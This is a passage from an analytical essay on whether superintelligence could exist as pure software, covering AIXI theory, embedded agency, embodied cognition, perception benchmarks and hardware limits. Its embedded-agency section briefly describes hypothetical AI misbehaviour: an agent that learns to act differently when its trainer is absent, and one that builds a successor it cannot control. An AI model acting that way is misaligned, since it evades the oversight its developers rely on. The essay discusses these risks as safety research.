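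Leike and Hutter constructed a reference machine that makes AIXI nearly certain that departing from a given policy will end its rewards. The policy can be any that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing. For that policy, a short program on this machine describes a world that behaves normally until the agent acts, then pays zero reward forever, an outcome they call hell. If this world gets 100 times the weight of all the ordinary possibilities together, and the highest possible reward is 1, any other action is worth at most 1/101, just under 0.01. As long as AIXI does nothing, the hell world and the ordinary ones predict the same observations, so no experience can change the odds. AIXI will therefore do nothing for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing.

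The same trick works with policies much worse than doing nothing. In a game that pays one point for each correct guess at a 0 or a 1, a rigged AIXI can indefinitely guess right only a third of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Measured with an ordinary reference machine, some versions of AIXI score arbitrarily close to the minimum. If the measure is rigged instead of the agent, doing nothing can score very close to the maximum.

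Hutter proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, so this property does not set AIXI apart. For any policy and any rival, some environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival.

They suggest dismissing the rigged machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring short translators between the chosen machine and a standard machine only moves the arbitrary choice to the standard machine. This requirement might also fail to exclude the rigged machines, because the one in the example above needs at most seven extra bits to run a standard machine's programs.

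A more promising remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends additions such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and acts as if it were true. But exploration can be dangerous. Leike and Hutter warn that one agent guaranteed to succeed eventually has to try actions it has good reason to think disastrous. They conclude that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but only relative to a reference machine.

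### Bennett's "computational dualism"

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett regards this result as a symptom of a much larger mistake. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), he compares the usual picture of software to René Descartes's picture of the mind. Descartes thought that a nonphysical mind moved the body through the pineal gland, a small organ in the brain. Bennett argues that AI researchers have replaced the mind with software, the body with hardware, and the gland with the interpreter, which turns a program into behaviour.

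Bennett writes f₁ for the program, f₂ for the interpreter and f₃ for the world in which the program is supposed to achieve something. The result is f₃(f₂(f₁)). The interpreter turns the program into behaviour, and the world determines whether that behaviour succeeds. Since the world responds only to f₂(f₁), nobody can say how well f₁ performs on its own. Bennett also denies that Hinton's "immortal" computations exist, because software is only ever a state of some hardware.

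For example, a toy robot stands facing north. A charger is two squares north and one square east of it, and a staircase leads down from the square directly to its south. The program is the bit string 0000100011, which the robot's controller reads two bits at a time. On controller A, 00 means "move forward", 10 means "turn right" and 11 means "stop". Controller B swaps the meanings of 00 and 10.

| Bits | Controller A | Controller B |
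|---|---|---|
| 00 | Moves one square north | Turns to face east |
| 00 | Moves one square north | Turns to face south |
| 10 | Turns to face east | Moves forward and falls down the stairs |
| 00 | Moves one square east, onto the charger | |
| 11 | Stops | |

The program and the world are the same in both cases, and only f₂ differs. So we can't say whether 0000100011 is a good program without specifying the controller.

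A small change would get the robot to the charger on controller B, however. An engineer could change the string to 1010001011, or keep the original string and add a translator that swaps 00 and 10 before they reach the controller. With the translator, the robot would make the same moves as on controller A, which is roughly what people mean when they say that two different computers run the same program.

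Bennett is right about interpreters, but the reference machine in Leike and Hutter's theorem is part of AIXI's design, not what runs it. AIXI uses this machine to judge how simple each possible world is. If someone could build AIXI, it would choose the same actions on silicon chips as on Babbage's wheels, given enough time. A bad reference machine would make it choose badly on both. The theorem therefore shows that an agent's initial assumptions matter a great deal, but not that its hardware does. Bennett says that he is stretching the notation when he applies his three functions to AIXI.

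### Making the mind part of the world

Bennett proposes rearranging the formula as f₂(f₃(f₁)). The interpreter now stands for the laws of nature, the world runs on it, and the mind is part of the world. He takes this idea from enactivism, the view that mind, body and surroundings are inseparable. When someone does a sum with pen and paper, for example, the pen and paper are part of the thinking.

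Bennett's formal version starts from the possible states of the world. A fact is true in some states and false in others, and any system that people can build has a finite vocabulary of facts. A task consists of some situations and the correct responses to them. Learning a task means finding, from a few examples, a policy that also gives the correct responses in other cases. Usually many policies fit the examples. AIXI would choose the one with the shortest description, but a description's length depends on the language it is written in. Bennett prefers the *weakest* policy, the one that rules out the fewest possibilities while still fitting the examples. He argues that if every task is equally likely, no other way of choosing a policy makes better use of examples.

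In Bennett's account, the upper limit of intelligence is the weakest correct policy combined with the vocabulary that leaves the most room for weak policies. Nobody can reach this limit, because real vocabularies are finite and very large ones make the calculations intractable. He concludes that AGI will be "safer, but more limited, than theorised".

The second half of that conclusion is true if the comparison is with AIXI, but Legg and Hutter had already said that no computer can run AIXI. People who forecast superintelligence compare machines with human beings, who also have bodies and finite vocabularies. Bennett's limit applies to both machines and people, but it doesn't show how far below it people are. He reasonably remarks that making someone more intelligent probably wouldn't improve their driving. But it might make them much better at designing drugs.

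His limit also depends on assumptions. He treats all tasks as equally likely because he thinks nothing in the world favors one goal over another. But a designer who expects some tasks to come up more often may do better with a different way of learning. And someone still has to choose a vocabulary for any system people can actually build.

The word "safer" has even less support. Bennett gives no separate argument for it, and a system could fall far short of the theoretical maximum and still be clever enough to do great harm. Behaviour that depends on the interpreter would, if anything, be a reason for concern, because a program that behaved well on one machine might behave badly on another.

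### Embedded agency and the anvil problem

Some researchers who fear superintelligence had criticized AIXI on similar grounds before Bennett did, but the criticism did not reassure them. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call AIXI "dualistic" and contrast two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only on the screen and affects only through the controller. His mind is large enough to hold every game he might be playing, and nothing in the game can alter his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it, and she is made of the same materials as everything else in it.

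AIXI resembles Alexei in that none of the worlds it considers can contain it, because those worlds are all computable and AIXI is not. Demski and Garrabrant object that Emmy has problems Alexei doesn't have, so even a good approximation to Alexei wouldn't solve them. Their objection isn't merely that nobody could run AIXI. They think theorists can learn a lot from impractical models, and that AIXI explains very well how Alexei works.

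An agent that reasons about itself as part of the world needs a way to think about choices it won't make. Suppose a program has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and it looks for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it can prove that the $5 would bring more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Now suppose it finds a proof that taking the $10 would bring $0, so it takes the $5. Since it doesn't take the $10, the statement "if it takes the $10, it gets $0" counts as true, because in logic a false condition implies anything. Demski and Garrabrant use Löb's theorem to show that a program with enough time to search will always find such a proof and take the $5. So besides saying, as Bennett does, that the mind is part of the world, somebody has to work out how an agent in that position should reason.

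Other problems directly affect safety. An agent that can improve itself might change its goals by mistake. It might build a successor too intelligent for it to control, or its search for good plans might produce a subsystem with goals of its own. These authors see the differences between real agents and AIXI as a reason to worry more, because nobody has an equally good theory of how real agents would behave.

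The anvil problem is an older and simpler illustration. In a 2008 blog comment, quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Anvil Problem*, Yudkowsky predicted that AIXI would sooner or later drop an anvil on its own head to see what happened. AIXI's formula assumes that AIXI will keep choosing the best action until its planning horizon. None of the worlds AIXI considers contains the computer it runs on, so it cannot represent that an anvil would smash that computer.

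Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, considers training AIXI to be careful by punishing it a little whenever it gets close to a cliff. He argues that AIXI would learn to predict the punishments but not what the fall would do to it. If it learned that the punishments came only when a trainer's hand was near the button, it might approach the cliff when the trainer was away.

Yudkowsky's diagnosis needs a qualification, because AIXI can represent an end to its observations, though not the destruction of the machinery that produces its decisions. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it considers stop producing output. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, in the sense that it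 will observe nothing more. AIXI's calculations treat death as equivalent to zero reward forever. The paper proves that an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death if rewards are positive. If all rewards are negative, it will seek death, because zero is then the best it can get. AIXI has to learn about its environment, and it becomes more confident of surviving with each step it survives, whatever the real danger.

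It may be possible to repair this. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied a variant of AIXI that tries to predict its own actions along with its observations. If an adversary chooses the actions, the variant can fail to learn even a world that repeats each action back to it. After a standard mathematical adjustment, it can learn any world without chance. They don't know whether the variant would ever choose the actions that cause it to fail on its own. They consider a version that uses *reflective oracles*, hypothetical devices that let an agent reason about agents as powerful as itself, more promising, but it still assumes unlimited computing power.

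Bensinger argues that an agent with AIXI's blind spot couldn't go through an intelligence explosion, because it couldn't understand the effects of changes to itself, and that it therefore isn't a plausible candidate for dangerous AI. This would support Bennett's prediction of safer AI if real systems had the same blind spot, but there is little reason to expect this. Language models don't use AIXI's formula, and they learn from text that contains a lot about computers, including how people switch them off.

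### What engineers can fix

People who build AI systems choose a machine, or a family of machines that carry out the same instructions, and test the program on it. They don't need a program that would be best on every conceivable machine. Once they have fixed f₂, it makes sense to say that one program is better than another, just as some strings steer the robot better than others on controller A.

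Engineers also have an answer to Leike and Hutter. The rigged AIXI stays passive because somebody gave it an overwhelming belief that acting is dangerous and no other information. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text before letting them act, and much of that text describes what happened when people acted, which gives the system evidence about actions it has never tried. That evidence couldn't refute a belief that acting is dangerous for this system alone, but developers have no reason to build one in.

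Leike and Hutter left AIXI without a proof that it is the best possible agent by any reasonable standard. Their result doesn't rule out highly capable software, and a superintelligence doesn't have to be the best possible agent. Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organizations of people. Existing systems have become very capable without any proof that they are optimal. The report's examples include AI systems that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted fixes, and that converted a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

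The toy robot example refutes the claim that intelligence belongs to the program, if that claim means that it makes no difference what runs the program. But superintelligence as pure software requires only that a better program can enormously increase what a suitable machine can do, and that anyone with a compatible machine can get the same abilities by copying the program. Neither Bennett's argument nor Leike and Hutter's theorem counts against this.

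Engineers have much less control over f₃. They can test a program and its machine in a laboratory or a simulation, but people will use the system in a world that differs from both. A system that did well in every test could still fail, or do harm, in a situation nobody had thought to test.

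## Does intelligence need a body?

The enactivism that Bennett drew on is one of several related views that philosophers, roboticists and psychologists have defended over the past half-century, often under the name *embodied cognition*. Their defenders argue that the way a body senses and acts shapes thought. If they are right, a program on a server would lack something that more computing power couldn't supply.

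"Intelligence needs a body" can mean at least three things, though:

- Nobody can acquire concepts without having had a body, or at least senses.
- Nobody can go on thinking without a body.
- Nobody can have physical skills, such as riding a bicycle, without a body.

Suppose an accident destroys all of a mathematician's sensation and movement, and she recovers a year later with a new theorem she worked out in the meantime. That would refute the claim that a mind needs a body to go on thinking. It wouldn't refute the claim that a mind needs a body to acquire concepts, because she learned to count when she could still see and feel. The claim that physical skills require a body could be true without much weakening the idea of superintelligence as pure software, since a program that out-thought every living chemist would be an extraordinary chemist even if it couldn't hold a test tube.

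Turing's example of Helen Keller is weaker evidence for intelligence without a body than it seems. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, points out that Keller had touch, smell, taste and the bodily senses, and was not born deaf or blind. Her education shows that a person can manage without sight and hearing, but not that one can manage without a body.

### The case for the body

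The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known early case that intelligence needs a body in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), drawing on Martin Heidegger. He argued that people get through the day mostly by know-how they have never put into words. A driver brakes for a ball rolling into the road without consulting a list of facts about balls and children. A computer that had only facts and rules would need more rules to pick out the facts that mattered, then rules for applying those rules, and so on. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because they have bodies, needs and a situation, so some things already matter to them.

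Dreyfus's objection was a good one against the AI of 1972, which consisted largely of explicit rules. It applies less clearly to neural networks, which learn what is relevant from examples without anyone having to state it. Chalmers suggests that training on huge amounts of text may give a language model much of the background that Dreyfus thought only a life in the world could provide.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made an engineering version of the argument. Robots of the 1970s and 1980s typically built a detailed internal map, planned a route on it and then moved, but the map could be out of date by then if someone had moved a chair. Brooks proposed that robots should keep sensing their surroundings instead of relying on a stored map, because "the world is its own best model." Herbert, a robot from his laboratory at MIT, collected empty drink cans this way, though no part of it held a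 plan for fetching a can. Its arm started to reach when its wheels stopped turning, and its hand closed when something broke a beam of light between the fingers.

Herbert shows how much a body can do with very little thought. But looking again works only for things within range of the sensors. Nobody can find out by looking whether an unbuilt bridge will stand up, or whether there is a largest prime number. A superintelligence would supposedly be good at such problems, which require some kind of internal model.

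The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson applied the argument to abstract thought. As Bakshi (2026) summarizes their view in *What General Intelligence Requires*, people construct abstract concepts from bodily experience through systematic metaphors. For example, people say that prices rise, friends are warm, and a student grasps an idea. Even if this is how people acquire concepts, it may not hold for everything that thinks. Bakshi includes grounding among 23 constraints on any general intelligence but grants that human intelligence is the only instance available for study. This makes it hard to tell which features of human intelligence are necessary for intelligence in general.

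The roboticist Moravec, whose forecasts of computing power influenced Vinge, observed in 1988 that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This is known as *Moravec's paradox*. He explained that evolution has been refining perception and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and only feels difficult because people are not very good at it yet.

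People often cite the paradox in favor of embodiment, but it seems to me a mistake to read it that way.

Moravec's paradox is that reasoning is easier for machines than physical skills are, and machines have managed to reason without bodies. The paradox therefore supports the claim about physical skills but, if anything, counts against the other two.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell criticizes forecasts of superintelligence more directly. *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists four fallacies of AI researchers, the last of which is that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell argues that people assume this when they predict human-level AI by comparing a computer's operations per second with a brain's. Mitchell also sees no evidence in psychology or neuroscience for a "pure rationality" separable from emotions and culture. This is a fair objection to Kurzweil's arithmetic,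 which leaves out the rest of the body, but it concerns human intelligence, which a machine doesn't have to copy.

### Thinking without ever having sensed

Critics of language models usually put the point in terms of *grounding*, the connection between a system's symbols or words and the things they stand for. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how a machine's symbols could come to mean anything, and called this the symbol grounding problem. Slides by Chalmers (2023), for *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, note that the required connection might be sensory, bodily or simply external. The usual argument against language models takes the sensory version:

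1. Language models lack the capacity to sense.
2. Genuine thought requires the capacity to sense.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

Chalmers mainly disputes the second premise. His counterexample is a *pure thinker*, a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental imagery. The Persian philosopher Avicenna imagined a precursor in the eleventh century, a man created floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, who would still affirm his own existence. The floating man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he could see if someone uncovered his eyes. Chalmers starts with a more modest example, an AI system that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

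We can conceive of a system that thinks without senses or a body, with no obvious contradiction, and Chalmers holds that such a system is therefore possible unless somebody finds a hidden reason why it isn't. The reason might be that all concepts contain something sensory, or that all thinking involves the body or movement. Chalmers finds that the evidence supports each of these claims for some thinking but not for all of it. For example, the concept of red probably contains something sensory, but the concept of two probably doesn't. Even the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who thinks human mathematical concepts have a sensory basis, allows that an AI's might not.

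Someone could still insist that only what humans do counts as thinking. Chalmers calls what the machine does instead "schminking", and argues that a machine that schminks would be on a par with a person who thinks. This seems right for the purposes of superintelligence, for the same reason that Chirimuuta's "alien" information processing would be no less powerful.

A pure thinker would have a strange, narrow mind. It could do logic and mathematics, think about itself, and speculate that there are three quantities somewhere that obey a certain law. It couldn't fully grasp what red or dancing is. It also couldn't think about Barack Obama, except perhaps as whoever fits some abstract description, because nothing would connect it to the man.

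Language solves much of this problem. Chalmers next imagines a *thinker/talker*, which takes in and produces text but has no other senses. When it reads that Obama was president from 2009, it can start to think about Obama, because a chain of speakers and writers connects the name to the man. People get most of their concepts of distant places and historical figures this way. The thinker/talker would still have only a secondhand idea of red.

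The argument is only about what is possible. Chalmers thinks a human being who had never sensed anything would very likely never learn to think, and he explicitly doesn't argue that language models think. The argument also doesn't provide a way to build a pure thinker. But a critic who says that a machine without senses *cannot* think now needs some other reason.

Forecasts depend more on the practical question of whether adding senses makes a system better at problems that aren't about the senses. Chalmers reports that OpenAI gave law exams and similar tests to two versions of its 2023 model GPT-4, one that took only text and one that also took images, and that their scores were usually equal or very close.

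### Grounding without a body

If senses aren't strictly necessary, perhaps some other contact with the world is. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, take this middle position. They define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, and grounding as tying symbols to something outside the symbols that behaves consistently. A body provides grounding, but they think a digital environment can provide it too. They count an agent as intelligent if it has four properties:

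1. *Motivation.* The agent has to rank some states above others. A system that only manipulates symbols has no basis for the ranking, so the values must come from something outside it.
2. *Prediction.* The agent has to anticipate what comes next. Language models do this very well from statistics alone, so Ma and Narayanan think that prediction needs no grounding.
3. *Understanding of causality.* The agent has to act and see what changes. This requires an environment with stable rules, but files and websites have stable rules.
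4. *Learning from experience.* The agent has to use past results to reach better states. Programs already do this in games that exist only inside a computer.

They conclude that intelligence doesn't require a body, because none of the four requires one. But they conclude that it requires grounding, because three of the four do, and the fourth, prediction, isn't intelligence on its own.

Ma and Narayanan chose the four properties by comparing five existing definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's. A critic could accept all four and still object that learning what happens when it clicks a button teaches an agent nothing about what happens when it drops a glass. Ma and Narayanan give two answers. The first is that intelligence means mastery of one's own environment, so an agent that lives on the internet doesn't need to know how glasses behave. This may work as a defense of intelligence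 without a body, but not of superintelligence, which has to exceed people in nearly every field, including surgery and materials science. Their second, better answer is that programs have learned some physics, such as the effects of gravity, from visual data alone.

Their argument is weaker on the resources this would take. They admit that learning physical intuition without a body would be "extremely inefficient" and that a body may be the only tractable way. They also concede that AI will probably arise first through embodiment, because it is so hard to build a simulated world that is rich and consistent enough. Their imaginary agent earns money online by selling code fixes and small programs, but they assume in a footnote that computation and energy are so abundant that running it costs essentially nothing. Otherwise, it might spend more on electricity than it earned. So they argue for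 what is possible in principle, which leaves open Chirimuuta's question about what people could feasibly build.

But they now seem to have conceded too much. The most capable AI systems of 2026 learned from text, images and digital tasks, without anyone first simulating a whole physical world or raising a robot.

### Why a robot might not count as embodied

Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) argue in *Glamour muscles* that ordinary robots don't have bodies in the relevant sense, which both camps so far have assumed they do. They compare such robots to muscles built for show. An ordinary robot turns inputs into outputs, as an image classifier does, and its designers decided in advance what counts as an input or an output. Choosing where to point its camera may help it learn faster, but a program with a large enough set of observations could learn the same things.

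On this account, living bodies help make and maintain themselves. Organisms that would benefit from sensing light can evolve eyes. A phone's behavior doesn't depend on whether anyone charges it, except where a programmer has added a low-battery warning, and a phone that "dies" works normally once recharged. The nearest thing to a counterexample is an experiment by the cybernetician Gordon Pask, who grew metal threads in a chemical solution and supplied more current to those that responded to sound. The threads developed a sensitivity to vibration that Pask had not designed into them.

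Beaulieu and Kriegman conclude that a program that can't move might, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a walking, talking robot. This is a problem both for people who hope to fix language models by giving them robot bodies and for critics who say language models aren't intelligent because they lack such bodies.

It isn't clear, though, that intelligence requires embodiment in their demanding sense. They argue mainly that a system that can remake itself could develop traits nobody planned and solve problems for which nobody knows what to measure. That would be valuable, but mathematicians prove theorems without growing new sense organs, and a system could out-think people while relying on a company for its electricity. An AI agent that writes its own tools also has some of the flexibility they want. They would answer that its designers still decided what it may change, which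 is true, but designers who let it write any program have ruled out little.

### Proofs

The progress of machines in mathematics suggests that abstract thought does not need a body. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, produced with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct. They had used two independent tools to compare the statement with the standard one and had run the proof through several separately written checkers.

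Alpöge has a body, so it matters which parts of the work were Alpöge's and which were Claude's. According to International Business Times's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that involved some mathematics Alpöge had not fully mastered. People have also solved hundreds of other long-standing open problems with AI since September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times's *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

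These results are very hard to reconcile with the view that abstract thinking requires a body at the time of thinking. They fit Ma and Narayanan's position well, because Lean is a good example of grounding without a body. It applies fixed rules and rejects any step that breaks them, however persuasive it sounds.

But a body should matter least in mathematics, which is also where Chalmers's pure thinker began. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, from Understanding AI, raises the possibility that this kind of ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so that a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. To find out whether a body matters elsewhere, we have to look at tasks closer to ordinary life.

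### Words for things one can touch

In *Nature Human Behaviour*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared language models' concepts with people's. They asked the models to rate about 4,400 English words that thousands of people had already rated for two earlier projects. Some ratings covered qualities such as how emotional a word is. Others covered how strongly people experience what the word refers to through each sense, or how much they use their hands, feet or mouth in dealing with it. The models agreed best with people on ratings that involved neither the senses nor movement, less well on the senses and least on movement. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on the visual ratings.

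This supports a limited version of the claim about acquiring concepts, that text alone leaves out the part of a human concept that a body would supply. Chalmers predicts roughly this for a thinker/talker. Other studies he cites found that a model trained on text arranges colors or directions in nearly the same pattern as a model that has seen images. The findings are compatible, since one can know that orange lies between red and yellow without knowing how vivid it looks. The ratings also don't test ability, so a model that misjudges how much people use their feet when they dance may still write a good manual for dancers.

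### Sight

Tests of perception show a more practical weakness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers tested 18 models on them repeatedly.

The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right on every repeated try and all four variants. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers across the models, and extra time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

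The 73 percent comes from an exam that overrepresents whatever models were bad at in the spring of 2026, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The figure doesn't mean that three quarters of all AI mistakes are visual. Google also reports in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that models improved significantly on the exam over six months.

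Sight is a weak point in other tests too. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), accuracy at counting things in pictures ranged from 4.6 to 27.5 percent, and on 61.8 percent of the counting questions no model gave the right answer. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failed answers by cause and attributes 53 percent to misperception, 41 percent to faulty inference about things the picture only implies, and 5 percent to errors in abstract reasoning. On questions about what someone could reach or do with an object, most errors were about size and fit. A defender of embodiment would expect this, because toddlers learn about size and fit physically, for example by getting stuck in small spaces.

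Poor vision is a different problem from lacking a body, though. *Lost in Perception* (2026) separated bad perception from bad reasoning by giving models correct descriptions of the pictures in physics and geometry problems and asking again. The models then solved a substantial share of the problems they had failed. Some remained unsolved, so perception wasn't the only trouble. The five models tested did not include the leading ones.

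The best evidence against a bodily explanation comes from *FlowBench* (2026), which tests spatial judgments that involve imagining a movement. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 94.2 percent of questions about relative position right, compared with 87.2 percent for people. On questions about whether things were within a certain distance, it scored 85.6 percent and people scored 71.3 percent. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so these gaps are only indicative. People were right 84 percent of the time when the movement left the answer unchanged but only 68.5 percent when it changed the answer, mainly because they failed to update the scene in their heads, despite a lifetime of moving around.

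### Hands

The case that intelligence needs a body remains strongest for physical skills, which still pictures can't test. In January 2026, Ma and Narayanan wrote that AI still suffered from Moravec's paradox. They gave the example of grasping an object, which people find easy but computers need enormous resources to do.

Knowledge from text and images transfers to physical action to some extent. Chalmers cites research in which a text model's internal representations could guide action after only brief further training. In 2025 Google DeepMind adapted its Gemini 2.0 model to control robot arms, which could then fold origami and pack a snack into a bag. Part of what the robots needed came from a model trained without a body, but they still needed training data from real movements. Folding origami in a demonstration also doesn't imply that a robot could work in an unfamiliar kitchen as a person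 does.

A superintelligence might be bad at physical work such as plumbing for some time. How much that would limit it depends on whether it could get people or other machines to do that work for it.

### Borrowed bodies

Defenders of embodiment respond to nearly all of this evidence by pointing out that language models learned from text written by people with bodies. Somebody had to burn a hand before anyone could write that stoves are hot. On this view, a language model is not an example of intelligence without a body, because it depends on the bodily experience of the millions of people who wrote that text.

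The premise is true, and Chalmers agrees that models trained only on text have an indirect sort of sensory grounding. The success of language models therefore doesn't show that a mind could develop with no bodies anywhere in its history. The premise also suggests a limit on what these models can learn. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know from physical experience but can't put into words, and a model can't learn from a text what its author was unable to write down.

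But the objection doesn't show that a system borrowing knowledge from people with bodies needs a body of its own. Physicists who have never worked at a particle accelerator use results from people who have, and they are still doing physics. Trott writes in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* that if humanlike understanding depends on embodiment, then models trained only on text can't understand language *in the way that humans do*. They might still use it to solve problems better than humans do.

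Not every capable program borrows in this way. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at the board game Go by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. People gave it the rules, but these contain very little about what it is like to have a body. Go is a narrow task, though, and nobody has trained a general-purpose system without human data.

For superintelligence as pure software, the more important fact is that the borrowing has already happened. The text exists, and every copy of a program can use it with almost no extra work. But a program that needed to know something no one has recorded, such as how a new alloy behaves under a drill, would need new measurements. These might come from a force gauge and a camera on somebody else's workbench.

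## Do hardware and energy set a ceiling?

Even a program that needs no body runs on chips and electricity. In September 2026 the largest operating AI data center was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. *AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the computing equipment in Colossus 2 draws 946 megawatts, about the output of a nuclear reactor. Kurzweil and Bostrom thought physics leaves machines a lot of room above the human level, but the computer scientist Tim Dettmers thinks that room has almost run out.

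Dettmers works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, and much of his research is about running AI models on less hardware. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues as follows:

1. Computation is physical. A chip has to bring data to the place where it computes, and moving data costs more than computing on it.
2. In any field, linear progress needs exponentially growing resources.
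3. GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, used to supply that growth by getting better. They peaked in performance per cost around 2018, and the one-off gains since then are nearly used up.
4. So AI companies now have to pay the exponential cost themselves. That leaves one or perhaps two more years of *scaling*, which means improving models by using more computing power.
5. A superintelligence trying to improve itself would face the same costs. It could fill gaps in what AI can do, but there would be no runaway growth.

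He concludes that the idea of superintelligence treats intelligence as "purely abstract and not grounded in physical reality". He also argues that AGI should include physical work, and that data for training robots is too expensive to collect. The robotics argument concerns only physical skills, so the argument about computation matters more here.

### Moving data

A processor keeps the data it will need soonest in small memories called caches. Dettmers points out that a chip's first, second and third caches use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because their data is further from the circuits that compute. Smaller transistors make computing much more efficient but help less with moving data, so designers give almost all of a chip's area to memory. He says an engineer could easily build a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations per second, but nobody could supply it with data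 fast enough to make it useful.

When a language model writes a reply for a single user, an Nvidia H100 chip uses only about 0.3 percent of its arithmetic capacity, because it can't read data from memory fast enough. The chip can perform about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second at 16-bit precision, but it can read only about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second from its main memory. To stay busy, it has to do about 300 operations with every byte it reads. For each word or fragment of a word in the reply, the chip reads each of the model's weights once. A weight takes up two bytes, and the chip does about two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition, which comes to about one operation per byte.

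Companies get around this by serving many users at once, so the chip can use each weight for all of them before reading the next. But the chip also has to store and read a record of each user's conversation, which it can't share between users.

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied to Dettmers in December 2025. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu argues that leading training runs often use only about 20 percent of their chips' capacity, and that finished models often use less than 10 percent when answering users. Together AI sells computing services, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but one of Fu's examples is easy to check. Nesov quotes Meta's report that it trained its largest Llama 4 model at 390 trillion operations per second per GPU, in 8-bit arithmetic. That is about 20 percent of an H100's 8-bit peak of about 1,980 trillion.

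Fu's figure allows at most a fivefold gain, and the real gain would be smaller because no large system runs at 100 percent. More importantly, Dettmers would also expect idle circuits, because a chip that can't get data fast enough leaves some of its computing capacity unused, however well it is programmed. Low utilization therefore supports both of their arguments, and they disagree about how much of the waiting better software could remove.

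An earlier example is FlashAttention, which Fu helped develop. It computes one of the main steps of a language model in small blocks, so the chip doesn't have to send large intermediate results to main memory and back. This gives the same answer much faster on the same chip. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu said AI agents had become good enough to help write programs of this kind, which are among the hardest to write well.

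Dettmers also calls the transformer, the design behind today's language models, "close to physically optimal" because it combines the simplest way of processing nearby information with the simplest way of bringing distant information together. This may be a good reason to think the transformer is efficient, but it falls well short of proving that no other design could do the same work with much less computing.

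### Linear progress and exponential resources

Suppose each equal step in a model's quality takes ten times as much computing as the last. As long as computing gets ten times cheaper between steps, every step costs the same. Once it stops getting cheaper, a company that paid $100 million for one step has to pay $1 billion for the next, then $10 billion, then $100 billion. The fifth step costs $1 trillion, and hardly anyone could pay $10 trillion for a sixth.

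This is why the third step of Dettmers's argument matters so much. The second step would be harmless if chips went on improving quickly.

Whether progress counts as linear depends on how one measures it, though. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the AI evaluator METR, introduced the *time horizon*. A model has a 50 percent time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at half of the tasks that take skilled people an hour. METR (2026) found that the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, growing about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

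The same data show linear progress from exponentially growing resources, as Dettmers predicts, if progress is counted in doublings, and exponential progress if it is counted in hours. An employer who wants a week's work done would care about the hours, so "linear" progress can have effects that feel far from linear.

Dettmers supports his second step with an example from physics, where colliders have become enormously expensive and have mostly ruled theories out. He also argues that new ideas in a mature field tend to be refinements of old ones. That claim is about returns to research effort and bears mainly on whether software can improve itself.

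### Landauer's limit

There is certainly a physical limit on computing. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

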